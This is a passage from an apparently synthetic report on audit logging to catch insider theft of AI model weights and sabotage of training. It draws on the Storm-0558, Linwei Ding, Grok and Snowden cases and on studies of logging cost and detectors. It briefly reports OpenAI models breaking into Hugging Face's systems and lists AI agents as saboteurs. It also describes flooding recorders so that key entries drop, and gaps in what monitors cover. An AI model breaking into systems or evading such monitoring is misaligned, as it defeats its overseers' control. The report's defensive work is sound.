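A triggered recording can't show what happened before the trigger. One remedy is a temporary store that keeps the last few hours of sessions or traffic and overwrites them unless an alarm goes off. This helps with fast thefts, but it means briefly recording everyone, so a company should restrict it to the few machines that hold the weights.

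### The actions and the threats they answer

In the table, "inferred" means that the placement is based only on the test. Where the table names a source, that source recommends keeping the record, although it may not use the same categories.

| Action | Main threats | When to record | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission changes | Stolen credentials, thieves, senior leaders | Every time | RAND, as security configuration |
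| Changes to logging | Administrators who run the logs | Every time | RAND, as security configuration |
| Reading, copying, exporting or decrypting weights | Thieves, stolen credentials | Every time | RAND; Hawkins for storage behind registries |
| Edits to training data and data filters | Saboteurs, AI agents | Every time | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Edits to training code, reward code, live runs and checkpoints | Saboteurs, AI agents | Every time | Ojewale and colleagues for configurations and reward models; inferred for live edits |
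| Changes to prompts, safety filters and the served model | Saboteurs, senior leaders | Every time | Banerjee and Aarne; Ojewale and colleagues |
| Emergency access | Insiders, stolen credentials | Every time, with commands | Ojewale and colleagues for emergency fixes; otherwise inferred |
| Shell logins on training nodes | Insiders, stolen credentials | Every time | Hawkins for heavy monitoring; inferred for every login |
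| Firmware and hardware management | Cloud provider's staff, technicians | Every time | Inferred |
| Outbound network rules | Thieves | Every time | RAND, as security configuration |
| Routine dataset reads | Data thieves | Samples or totals; all reads of personal data | Inferred, except for personal data |
| Read-only status queries | Intruders exploring the system | Registry, key store and account directory only | Inferred from Hawkins's searches |
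| Full session content | Insiders, stolen credentials | On machines with the newest weights, or after a trigger | Inferred |
| Packet capture | Thieves | After a trigger | Inferred |

Companies can't yet compare these placements with an official list. NIST is still developing the guidelines in its overlay project, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, and says they will address components such as training data and model weights. NIST's guidance for AI developers treats certain model files as critical for security, but NIST says the resources that would link the controls in SP 800-53 to those files are still pending.

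## What past incidents show about missing and surviving logs

The case for always logging certain actions has so far relied mostly on invented figures and on attacks staged by testers. Real incidents are a harder test of that case. Four questions apply to each incident: what was in the record, whether the record existed by default or because someone chose to keep it, who read it and when, and what nobody could ever establish. These incidents involve human intruders and insiders, unlike the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. None is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, so they apply to such a theft only by analogy.

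### Government email in 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers read Microsoft-hosted email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group's targets included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, published the fullest account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

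When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that the mail servers accept as proof of identity, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could sign its own tokens and did not need anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Because of a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens, those signed with the consumer key also gave access to business and government mailboxes.

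The State Department noticed first. Its MailItemsAccessed log recorded access to mailboxes, the email counterpart of the file-read entries that AWS leaves off by default. At the time, Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive licence, which State had bought. State's analysts had also written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag applications that accessed mailboxes in unusual ways. They saw anomalies on June 15 and several alerts from the rule on June 16. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

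The first alert came quickly, but not soon enough to prevent the loss. State told the FBI that the intruders were in its mailboxes from June 13 to June 20, so they kept their access for several days after that alert. They took about 60,000 emails from State alone.

The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft first said the hackers had got in on June 21, then provided logs showing that they had first gained access on June 6. Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for Commerce, but this captured only new activity. Microsoft had never collected MailItemsAccessed entries for customers without the licence, so nobody could supply the earlier ones. Microsoft shared parts of another log and some network addresses, but these were not enough for Commerce to complete its own assessment.

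British victims had the same problem, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not fully check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. On Microsoft's initial advice, the centre spent the first two days collecting phones and other devices, on the theory that the hackers had stolen tokens from them.

The cybersecurity agency CISA reproduced the intruders' method of extracting email and concluded that it always generated MailItemsAccessed events. Whether a victim had a record of its email being read therefore depended on its licence, not on the intruders' skill.

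### The key that nobody saw leave

Microsoft's own gap was more serious. It never found out how or when Storm-0558 got the key. Its investigators worked through 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. In a September 2023 post, the company said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed and saved the key in a file of its memory contents, which the hackers had reached through an engineer's account they had compromised in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024.

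The 2021 break-in did happen, and the hackers looked for documents about identity systems, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the break-in to the stolen key. Microsoft also searched for a malicious insider and found nothing. Because it lacked the logs to trace the theft, that result is only weak evidence that no insider was involved.

The start date of the email intrusion is also uncertain because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft published a date of May 15, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier.

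Investigators were lucky that no legitimate system was using the key once Microsoft had invalidated it, so every further attempt to sign with it had to come from the hackers. This helped Microsoft find the affected accounts, including those of customers with no useful logs. A stolen copy of a model's weights provides no similar evidence, because the thief never has to contact the developer again.

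Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give standard customers many of the log types it had reserved for premium ones, and would extend their default retention from 90 to 180 days. The board recommended that all cloud providers go further by supplying logs of all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider's own staff, at no extra charge, and that they keep them for at least six months.

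For signing keys, it recommended logging all access and keeping the entries for as long as a key is in use plus at least two years, with ten years or more for some valuable logs. Under that rule, records from 2016 would still have existed in 2023, because the key was still in use. The same reasoning suggests keeping records of checkpoint reads for a long time. A company cannot cancel a copied model the way it can cancel a signing key, so the retention period should probably depend on how long the model stays valuable to a thief.

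### Linwei Ding and Google's old upload records

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, had legitimate access to confidential designs for the company's AI chips and data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he took them between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection.

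Google chose to log employees' activity on its network, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also kept badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication records in a separate database, which software and human analysts checked for signs of trouble.

The first upload Google detected was on December 2, 2023, when Ding, who was in China, sent more files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him on December 8. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

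Google's logs had contained entries showing the theft for 8 to 19 months. The indictment does not explain whether anyone looked at them on or after December 8 and missed the pattern, or whether nobody searched that far back until the news from Beijing. Either way, outside information about Ding made the old entries look important.

The logs were useful only because Google still had them. The table shows what the search on December 29, 2023, would have found under several retention periods, assuming that every upload left an entry.

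| Retention period | 2022–23 uploads still in the log |
|---|---|
| 90 days | None |
| 6 months | None |
| 12 months | Those from about the last four months |
| 18 months | All except those from the first five or six weeks |
| 30 months | All |

The board recommended keeping customers' access logs for at least six months, which is also the shorter end of the range that France's data protection regulator usually advises. If Google had kept its logs for just six months, it would have had only the December upload and Ding's explanation of it. This is one case, and a company may have good privacy reasons to delete most records sooner, but it is a strong argument for keeping the short entries about sensitive files longer than the rest.

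Other records in the case were misleading. Ding's badge opened the door of his Google office on December 4, 6 and 8, while he was in China. Google's investigators saw on the entrance camera's footage that another employee was scanning Ding's badge. Google had an alert for an account that logs in from one place while its owner's badge registers in another, but the indictment does not say whether it went off. The badge log correctly recorded the scans but misidentified the person who made them. An audit log has the same problem when engineers share an administrator account.

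Investigators could also count the files because they recovered the copies. The FBI searched Ding's accounts under a warrant in January 2024. The US Department of Justice first alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 files, then raised the number to more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. If he had used a portable drive, or a storage service outside the reach of a US warrant, prosecutors might have had only the upload entries as evidence, or no evidence at all.

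The logs were much less useful for proving why Ding did it. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). On August 20 the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts, finding no indication that he intended to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government (order quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

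Ding did not need administrator privileges to take the documents, so his case supports logging data that leaves the network more directly than logging privileged actions. A theft of weights would produce far larger transfers, but the thief might not send them through a laptop the employer monitors.

### The other xAI and ByteDance cases

In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files before he left to join OpenAI. The complaint alleges that he deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed files before uploading them. xAI also says that he admitted taking files when it confronted him. These are one side's claims. If they are accurate, the records on his own machine were the easiest for him to destroy, and xAI must have had other evidence to confront him with.

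ByteDance sued a former doctoral intern in Beijing over alleged sabotage. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company says that he tampered with code for a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and that it dismissed him in August. It wants 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

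ByteDance can date the tampering to particular months, so it presumably had a code history, job records or witnesses. Any view about which of these led the company to the intern is also an inference. Public sources do not establish whether the relevant logging was on by default or who first read the entries.

The size of the damage is also in dispute. Rumours on Chinese social media in October 2024 described serious harm to ByteDance's main language model. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company dismissed claims of losses involving millions of dollars and thousands of processors. ByteDance says the interference affected a research project in its commercial technology team but no official projects.

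An outsider can't check either version. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, including faulty hardware and ordinary bugs, so anyone estimating the cost of the sabotage has to separate the runs that failed because of the edits from those that would have failed anyway. A record of each edit and the training step at which it took effect would make it possible to separate them. Without that record, the company may have to guess, and in a lawsuit it has an interest in the answer.

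### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had bypassed its review process for such changes.

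A time that exact suggests that some system recorded the edit. xAI's statement did not identify the system, so it is unclear whether the entry came from a standard code repository or from logging that xAI had chosen to set up. It is also unclear whether anyone at xAI read the entry before users started posting Grok's strange answers. In both months, the public signs of trouble came from the chatbot's behaviour.

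xAI's statement also left out who made the May change and why. The company may know. But even a perfect entry would name only an account, and could not settle whether its owner acted alone, followed an instruction from someone senior, or had lost control of the password. An approval record would help with the second possibility, but the edit had bypassed approval.

After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a dated history of the text, but they would need a record from the serving system to confirm that Grok is using the published version.

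These changes were easy to notice because thousands of people saw their effects in Grok's answers within hours. A prompt that slants answers only slightly could stay in place for months, and investigators would have to depend on old edit records, as in the earlier example of the data filter.

### What Edward Snowden took

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor in Hawaii and former systems administrator, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. Even after he identified himself publicly, the agency could not establish exactly what he had copied.

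The New York Times reported in December 2013 that investigators might never know the full extent of what Edward Snowden took from the NSA, partly because the agency's Hawaii site lacked up-to-date software for monitoring staff activity on its network. Officials told the newspaper that the equipment at headquarters would almost certainly have caught him. Nobody can test that claim, and the officials had reason to present the failure as a local one.

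The published numbers differ by more than a factor of ten. In November 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, estimated that Snowden had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 documents with reporters. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee report said that he had removed about 1.5 million. The first number counts documents shared and the second counts documents taken, but Snowden also disputed the higher counts. He told Wired in 2014 that he had tried to leave traces so investigators could tell which documents he had copied and which he had only looked at, and that the investigators seemed to have missed those traces.

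Snowden's job made the distinction harder to draw, because administrators move and back up large numbers of files as part of their ordinary work. Even a record of access may not show which files an administrator kept. This is another reason to record the amount of data and the destination for each checkpoint read. Without those details, a company that suspects an administrator would have to assume that he took every model he accessed.

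Not knowing what was taken can do more harm than the theft itself. An agency that doesn't know which documents are gone has to treat all the exposed programmes as compromised. An AI developer in the same position might have to assume that a rival had obtained an unreleased model, and could not tell which of its safeguards the rival had been able to study.

### Incidents that never become public

We know about all these incidents because someone noticed something, often with the help of a record. They are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often logs catch misuse, or how much misuse there is.

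Invented figures show how far the sample could mislead. Suppose insiders commit 1,000 thefts, and half leave a useful record. Suppose 60 per cent of the thefts with a record become public, but only 5 per cent of the others. The public would hear of 300 thefts with a record and 25 without. Someone who studied those 325 cases would find useful records in 92 per cent of them and might conclude that companies log nearly everything important. But useful records would be missing for half of all the thefts, including 475 of the 675 that never became public.

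Some kinds of misuse are more likely to become public than others. Leakers who go to journalists reveal the leak themselves, and crude sabotage causes visible failures. Someone who steals a copy of a model and runs it quietly does neither, so public cases are least likely to include this kind of theft. The lack of a publicly confirmed insider theft of weights from a leading developer is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

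Companies also choose what to disclose. They can dismiss an employee quietly, and many details become public only because a prosecutor files charges or a company sues. Prosecutors and companies then select the evidence that supports their case. ByteDance confirmed the intern's dismissal only after rumours spread (Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*).

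A single case can still show that something is possible, even if it isn't typical. Ding's case shows that old transfer records can expose a theft that a company missed at the time, and the Storm-0558 case shows that a large company can lose a critical secret and have no log of how it left.

Storm-0558 also comes closest to a fair comparison, because Microsoft identified 21 of the 22 victim organisations by tracing the hackers' activity, not through the victims' own logs. The same group attacked all 22 with the same method over roughly the same weeks, and the State Department, which raised the alarm, had the fuller log. But State also had analysts with three years' experience of odd mailbox activity and a rule they had written themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. Since few if any of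 the other victims had bought the licence, the comparison can't separate the value of the log from the skill of the people reading it.

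## What fuller logging costs

The Commerce Department had no record of the intruders reading its email because it had not bought the licence that included such logging. An AI company that doesn't log file reads may be saving money in a similar way.

Producing a log entry takes processor time on the machine where the action happens. Cloud providers usually charge by the event to deliver entries to a log store, and by the gigabyte to store them and index them for fast searching. People or programs then have to review the entries. Logging can also slow the system it records, and on a training cluster this means expensive chips do less work. Only delivery, storage and indexing have list prices, and they may well be the smaller part of the total cost.

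### The provider's bill for one training run

In July 2026, AWS charged $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered, which include file reads and writes. It delivered one copy of management events, such as permission changes, for free and charged $2 per 100,000 for further copies. A company that makes 50,000 permission changes a year would pay $1 for a second copy of that year's entries.

Take a training run that uses 16,384 accelerators for 54 days, with each accelerator writing one checkpoint file an hour. That makes 21.2 million files. If the software sends each file in 64 parts, and each part leaves its own entry, the log gains 1.36 billion entries. If the training jobs also read their datasets 10,000 times a second, they add 46.7 billion more. (The earlier decision test spread the same number of reads over a year.)

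The last column of the table uses the price of CloudTrail Lake, an AWS service that keeps entries searchable for a year at $0.75 per gigabyte. At an assumed 1.5 kilobytes per entry, the dataset reads alone take up about 70 terabytes.

| Activity | Entries | Delivery | Indexing, with a year's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint files, one entry each | 21.2 million | $21 | $22 |
| Checkpoint files, 64 entries each | 1.36 billion | $1,360 | $1,420 |
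| Dataset reads | 46.7 billion | $46,700 | $48,900 |

Delivering and indexing the entries for checkpoint parts and dataset reads would cost about $98,000, plus the charge for the bucket that stores them. The run uses 21.2 million accelerator-hours, which cost $42.5 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the $98,000 adds about 0.23 per cent. Checkpoint entries account for less than $3,000 of the logging cost, so a company that won't pay to log dataset reads could still easily afford to log checkpoint parts.

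These prices cover only files in AWS's own storage. To log reads from local disks, the company has to run its own recorder.

### Searching the entries and reading them

AWS charges $0.005 for each gigabyte a search scans. If the entries shrink to about a third of their size, as in AWS's pricing examples, searching all 48 billion once would cost just over $100. AWS also sells automatic anomaly detection for data events, which would cost about $14,000 for each type of anomaly.

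Analysts can cost far more than AWS. If one log entry in a million takes an analyst ten minutes to review, the run creates 8,000 hours of work. At $100 an hour, that is $800,000, about eight times the AWS bill. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the true rate depends mostly on how many false alarms the company's rules produce.

A shortage of staff also hindered the US government's attempt to expand logging. Memorandum M-21-31 gave agencies until August 2023 to reach its advanced tier. The Government Accountability Office found that only three of 23 agencies had done so by then. Three more were at the basic tier, and the other 17 were at the lowest tier, "not effective". Government Executive (2023) identifies the three that reached the advanced tier as the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture.

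The bottom tier includes agencies that had met some of the most critical requirements, so an agency in that tier may still have logged a good deal. According to MeriTalk, seven of the agencies that missed the deadline expected to reach the advanced tier between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, three gave dates only for the basic tier, and ten gave no updated date.

The agencies told GAO that they weren't fully prepared for cyber incidents because they lacked staff, had technical problems with event logging, and received too little information about threats. These reasons cover incident preparedness in general, so it is unclear how much each problem delayed logging. The price of storage isn't among them, although OMB cited cost when it repealed the memorandum in May 2026. As of that month, the Commerce Department had still not given GAO enough evidence that it met the requirements.

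Even with fewer and newer systems than most agencies, an AI company needs both engineers to connect each log source and analysts who know what normal activity looks like.

### Recording what happens on the nodes

A recorder on an accelerator node typically logs system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. A busy machine can make millions of these a second, so recording them takes substantial processor time.

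In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested existing recorders on a small two-core computer. One workload imitated a mail server, and the other repeatedly started a tiny program. The standard Linux recorder, auditd, lost no entries but made the mail-server workload run about eight times slower and the other about five times slower. Sysdig, a popular alternative, captured everything only after the researchers slowed the workloads to about a third of their normal speed. In the mail-server test, two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF, missed file creations and deletions: CamFlow missed about 66 per cent of them and ProvBPF about 98 per cent.

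The researchers then built their own recorder, eAudit, which saves time by handling entries in batches. Putting an entry in the shared queue takes about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that writes entries to disk takes another 2.9. A recorder that does both for every call can handle only a few hundred thousand calls a second. eAudit collects 100 entries on each processor core before it queues them, and wakes the writing program once every eight batches. This cuts the average time for these steps to about 0.01 microseconds a call. eAudit doesn't hold back entries for calls that attackers often use to gain privileges.

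On a 12-core machine, eAudit lost no records, even at 17 million calls a second. On average it used 3.1 per cent as much processor time as the workloads. But the workloads took 18 per cent longer to finish, or 5.8 per cent longer excluding three tests designed to make as many calls as possible. A company that rents its cluster by the hour should care more about the longer running time than the extra processor time.

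Other researchers have since tested eAudit with slightly worse results. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lost up to 4.9 per cent of its data under heavy load on virtual machines with 36 logical cores. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) found no losses but measured 12 per cent more processor time when the workload was writing files.

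Tamper evidence can add much more overhead and lead to lost data. Zhao and colleagues tested QuickLog2, an auditd-based recorder that lets auditors detect altered entries. It lost 31 to 98 per cent of its data and used 16 to 895 per cent as much processor time as the workloads. Machines running it often crashed during the mail-server test. When the researchers added their own cryptographic protection to eAudit, its losses rose to 10 to 52 per cent. Their new system, Nitro, combines recording and protection in one design and lost at most 2.2 per cent.

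Results for the same software can differ sharply. auditd lost nothing when Sekar and colleagues tested it, but Houssel and colleagues found that SPADE, which gets its entries from auditd, lost 91 to 99 per cent. Differences in settings and workloads may explain this. *Are we there yet?* (2023) reports that recorders increased a web server's overhead by up to 821 per cent on single-core machines, and by less on machines with more cores. A company should therefore test a recorder on its own jobs. It could do this as Houssel and colleagues did, by performing an action a known number of times and counting the entries.

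None of these tests used an AI training job. Training runs mostly on the accelerators and probably makes fewer system calls than a mail server, so the slowdown could be well below 5.8 per cent. But even a 1 per cent slowdown of the example run would cost $425,000, more than four times the AWS bill.

Recording every system call on every node could also produce a very large log. Sekar and colleagues estimate that Sysdig would write over 400 gigabytes a day on one machine, even at a tenth of the rate in their mail-server test. With eight accelerators to a server, the example cluster has 2,048 servers, which would write about 44 petabytes during the run. Indexing it all at AWS's $0.50 a gigabyte for outside data would cost about $21 million, or half the computing bill. eAudit's files are about a tenth the size of Sysdig's, so indexing them would cost roughly $2 million. A company could reduce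 the cost much further by logging only the calls that open checkpoint files, start programs or make network connections.

### Waiting until an entry is safe

Most recorders hold new entries in memory for a moment before writing them to disk. If the machine crashes in that moment, the entries disappear, although the actions they describe may already have happened. A system can prevent this by saving each entry before it allows the action, but then every action has to wait for the disk.

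Beshane (2026) measured this delay in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, using a prototype that decides whether to allow requests to an AI system and issues a signed receipt for each decision. The table gives the results with four workers sending requests at once.

| When the prototype answers | Median wait | Requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Without making a record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
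| After passing the entry to the operating system | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| After the operating system reports that the entry is on disk | 16 milliseconds | About 240 |

The prototype saves entries one at a time to keep them in order, so adding workers only lengthens the queue. The wait for the disk was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight.

For rare actions this delay hardly matters. If a company makes 50,000 permission changes a year and each waits 4 milliseconds, the total delay is 200 seconds a year. Checkpoints can cause much longer delays, because all 16,384 accelerators may each write a file at the same moment. At 243 entries a second, saving one entry for each file takes 67 seconds. If training stops for that long every hour, the company loses 1.9 per cent of the run, worth about $800,000. With 64 entries for each file, an hour's entries would take 72 minutes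 to save, so the log would fall further behind every hour.

A production system could do better by using many log writers or saving entries in groups. Beshane's figures come from one author's prototype on a single Apple computer, and they leave out network delays and the time to copy entries to a second machine. The paper replaces an earlier one whose performance claims were not reproduced by the released prototype. Still, the hundredfold gap between the second and third rows is large enough that a company should decide which actions need to wait.

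The receipts allow a compromise for the other actions. In the faster mode, the action goes ahead at once, and each receipt includes a note that the log entry was not yet safely on disk. An auditor who later finds a receipt without a matching entry knows that a crash could explain it.

### When the log stops working

Sooner or later a log disk fills up or the connection to the log store breaks. The company then has to either block the actions it can't record or let them run unrecorded, and it should decide which before the failure happens. Beshane's prototype stops accepting new requests when it fails to save an entry. Many of the recorders that Sekar, Zhao and Houssel tested keep running and drop entries.

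Attackers can exploit either choice. Sekar and colleagues warn that an attacker may wait for a busy period, or create one with harmless-looking activity, so that the recorder drops the entries that matter. If the system blocks unrecorded actions instead, the same flood of activity could halt training, at a cost of about $33,000 for each hour the example cluster is idle.

When logging fails, the company can decide separately for each kind of action whether to block it or let it continue. Permission changes, exports of weights and changes to logging are rare and can usually wait until an engineer fixes the log, so the system should block them. Dataset reads and health checks should continue. Routine checkpoint writes should probably continue too, because if the system blocks them and a machine then fails, the company may lose hours of training.

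If the system refuses every login it can't record, a logging failure locks out the engineers who could repair the log. A small backup recorder on a separate machine would allow emergency access while still recording the session. After any failure, the log should show when the gap began and ended and, if possible, how many entries are missing, because an investigator could otherwise mistake the gap for a period without activity.

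### Ways to spend less

A company can filter out log entries it doesn't want, and it saves more by filtering them earlier. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers (isolated packages of software that share one operating system) and recorded activity in only one. The table shows the extra processor time used by a recorder attached to Linux's security checks.

| Where the filter acts | Starting programs | Writing files |
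|---|---|---|
| Before the recorder runs | 0.45% | 7.89% |
| Inside the recorder | 0.85% | 8.55% |
| After the recorder has written the entry | 1.66% | 9.55% |

Filtering early cut the overhead by almost three-quarters for a workload that started programs, but by less than a fifth for one that wrote files. But with early filtering, an intruder who moves to the other container leaves no log entries. Filtering late is slower and writes twice as many entries, but the company can go back to them later.

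The recorder in this test also skips operations that a security rule has refused, so it adds less overhead than recorders that have to check the outcome separately. Houssel and colleagues note that refused attempts can show what an attacker was trying to do. For a checkpoint store, where a refused read may be the first sign of trouble, the lower overhead is probably not worth losing those records.

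Removing duplicates can shrink a log substantially. Nitro-R, a version of Nitro, drops an entry if the same process made the same call with the same details within the past second. Zhao and colleagues report that it cut redundant entries by 88 per cent in stress tests and 50 per cent in ordinary workloads. Processor overhead fell less, by 24 and 11 per cent respectively, although the paper's introduction gives 34 per cent.

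Duplicate removal could keep an investigator of stolen weights from learning how much of a checkpoint was copied. A program that copies the file in equal chunks may make thousands of identical-looking read calls, and the shortened log might show only a few of them, enough to establish only that the program had read the file. Zhao and colleagues themselves recommend the full version for financial firms, government and critical infrastructure.

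A company that wants a random sample of AWS events generally has to take it after delivery, because AWS's filters select events by properties such as the name of the call. Keeping one dataset read in 200 would cut the indexing cost from $48,900 to about $240, but the company would still pay the $46,700 delivery charge. AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events, which show how often users accessed data and which actions were most common. Summarizing the dataset reads would add about $14,000. The company could index the summaries and leave the full entries in ordinary storage, but its analysts could no longer search quickly for a single file.

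Shorter entries reduce storage and indexing charges, but not per-event charges. Nitro, for example, shortens entries with little drawback by replacing the name of each system call with a number, which analysts can read with the right software. Dropping fields, such as the destination of each checkpoint read, saves more space but permanently loses that information.

Older entries can move to cheaper storage. After the first year, AWS charges $0.023 a month for each compressed gigabyte in CloudTrail Lake. Keeping the dataset entries searchable for 30 months, the total retention period M-21-31 once required, would add about $8,600 to the first year's price.

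A company could also skip indexing at first and keep the entries as compressed files, which AWS estimates are typically a fifth to a tenth of the original size. If it later needs to investigate, it can import them into CloudTrail Lake for $0.50 per uncompressed gigabyte, or about $600 for one day of dataset reads and $32,600 for the whole run. Importing everything later therefore costs less than indexing it from the start. Until the import finishes, though, analysts can't search the entries, and automatic alerts that depend on the index won't work. AWS also won't import entries older than the new store's retention period, so investigating an 18-month-old theft requires a store that keeps entries for longer than that.

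## Whether reviewing logs catches insiders

In the example training run, analysts' time cost about eight times as much as AWS's charges for the log. The benefit depends on how the company uses the entries. Reviewers can look for misconduct while it is happening, reconstruct it after someone has noticed a problem, or tell staff that the logs are reviewed, which may deter some of them. Most published research is about detecting misconduct as it happens, which is the hardest of the three.

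### Sixty false alarms a day

Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, and each takes 200 privileged actions a day, mostly through scripts. That makes 600,000 actions a day, or 219 million a year. Suppose also that five of those are malicious, and that a detector catches all five but wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of innocent actions. It would raise about 60 false alarms a day, or 21,900 a year, so only about 0.02 per cent of its alerts would point to a malicious action.

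Two analysts spending ten minutes on each alert could review 60 a day. But they would see a real case only once every 73 days on average, after about 4,380 false alerts. An analyst who has closed thousands of alerts as harmless will probably close the real one too.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If π is the share of actions that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious actions the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent actions it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

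*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

In the example, π is about one in 44 million. The detector already catches everything, so the company can improve the result only by lowering *f* or raising π. For half the alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 44 million.

### Rules for rare actions

A narrow rule does better because it ignores most innocent actions. Suppose the company flags a read of the weights only when the account has no approved job or ticket for that checkpoint. Suppose also that two of the five malicious actions trigger this rule, and that innocent staff trigger it 300 times a year because a ticket expired overnight or someone forgot to request one.

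| What raises an alert | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the general detector finds unusual | 21,900 | 5 | 0.02% |
| Reads of weights outside an approved job | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| The same, after the company tidies up its tickets | 50 | 2 | 3.8% |

The last row shows that better record-keeping can help as much as a better detector. These alerts are also quick to resolve, since an analyst can ask the engineer and her manager what the read was for. However, the rule misses the other three malicious actions and any theft by someone whose approved job includes reading that checkpoint.

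Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) report in *Facade* that well-tuned rules work very well against known behaviour. But they consider it nearly impossible to cover everything with up-to-date rules, because attackers' methods and a company's own systems change so quickly. They therefore recommend adding a detector for unusual behaviour.

### Google's test with fifteen volunteers

Their own detector, Facade, has been in use at Google since 2018. When someone opens a file, Facade compares the people they work with (those who share meetings, code reviews, managers or a budget with them) with the people who have opened that file before. An engineer who opens a document her teammates use gets a low suspicion score, while someone from an unrelated team who opens it gets a high one.

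Facade can be trained without examples of real theft. Its developers took a year of ordinary activity, assumed that nearly all of it was innocent, and created artificial suspicious events by pairing one person's circle of colleagues with a file that somebody else had opened. The model learned to tell the real pairs from the mismatched ones. In effect, it estimates how much more likely someone with those colleagues is to open the file than staff in general, so opening a file doesn't look suspicious just because the file is rarely used.

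To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks using their normal credentials to look for sensitive information outside their own work. One of the four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigators attributed 980 logged events to these mock attacks, and Facade had to find them among the activity of more than 100,000 staff.

Reviewing individual events proved too labour-intensive. The most suspicious-looking attack event ranked in the top 0.0003 per cent of events, but at roughly 10 billion events a year, analysts would have to check about 80 a day to reach it. The top 0.001 per cent contained only four of the 980 attack events.

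The researchers then ranked people by their previous seven days of activity and assumed that analysts would audit the ten highest each day, skipping anyone they had audited in the past week. This found three or four of the fifteen attackers. If analysts did ten audits on each day of a two-week exercise, about one audit in 40, or 2.5 per cent, would find an attacker. That is far better than 0.02 per cent, but the rate would probably be lower in practice because Google presumably has fewer than fifteen real insiders at work in a typical fortnight.

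At least eleven attackers escaped detection, even though the test favoured Facade. The volunteers searched outside their normal work, which is the behaviour Facade is designed to find, and Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they audited. They acknowledge that Facade can't catch a rogue employee who opens sensitive files related to his own job. The researcher in the earlier example, who already had permission to download checkpoints, would be one such employee. Facade also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, and Kantchelian and colleagues don't yet know how best to handle commands typed into a shell.

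Some of Facade's simplifications would also matter if a company used it to protect weights. It doesn't distinguish between viewing, running and sharing a file, and it keeps only one event per person and file every two hours, so an unmodified version would treat a brief look at a checkpoint the same as a full download. It also drops the first access to any file, because there is no history to compare it with, so it would not score the first read of a newly made copy. The narrow rule about approved jobs would cover that read.

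### Tests on invented companies

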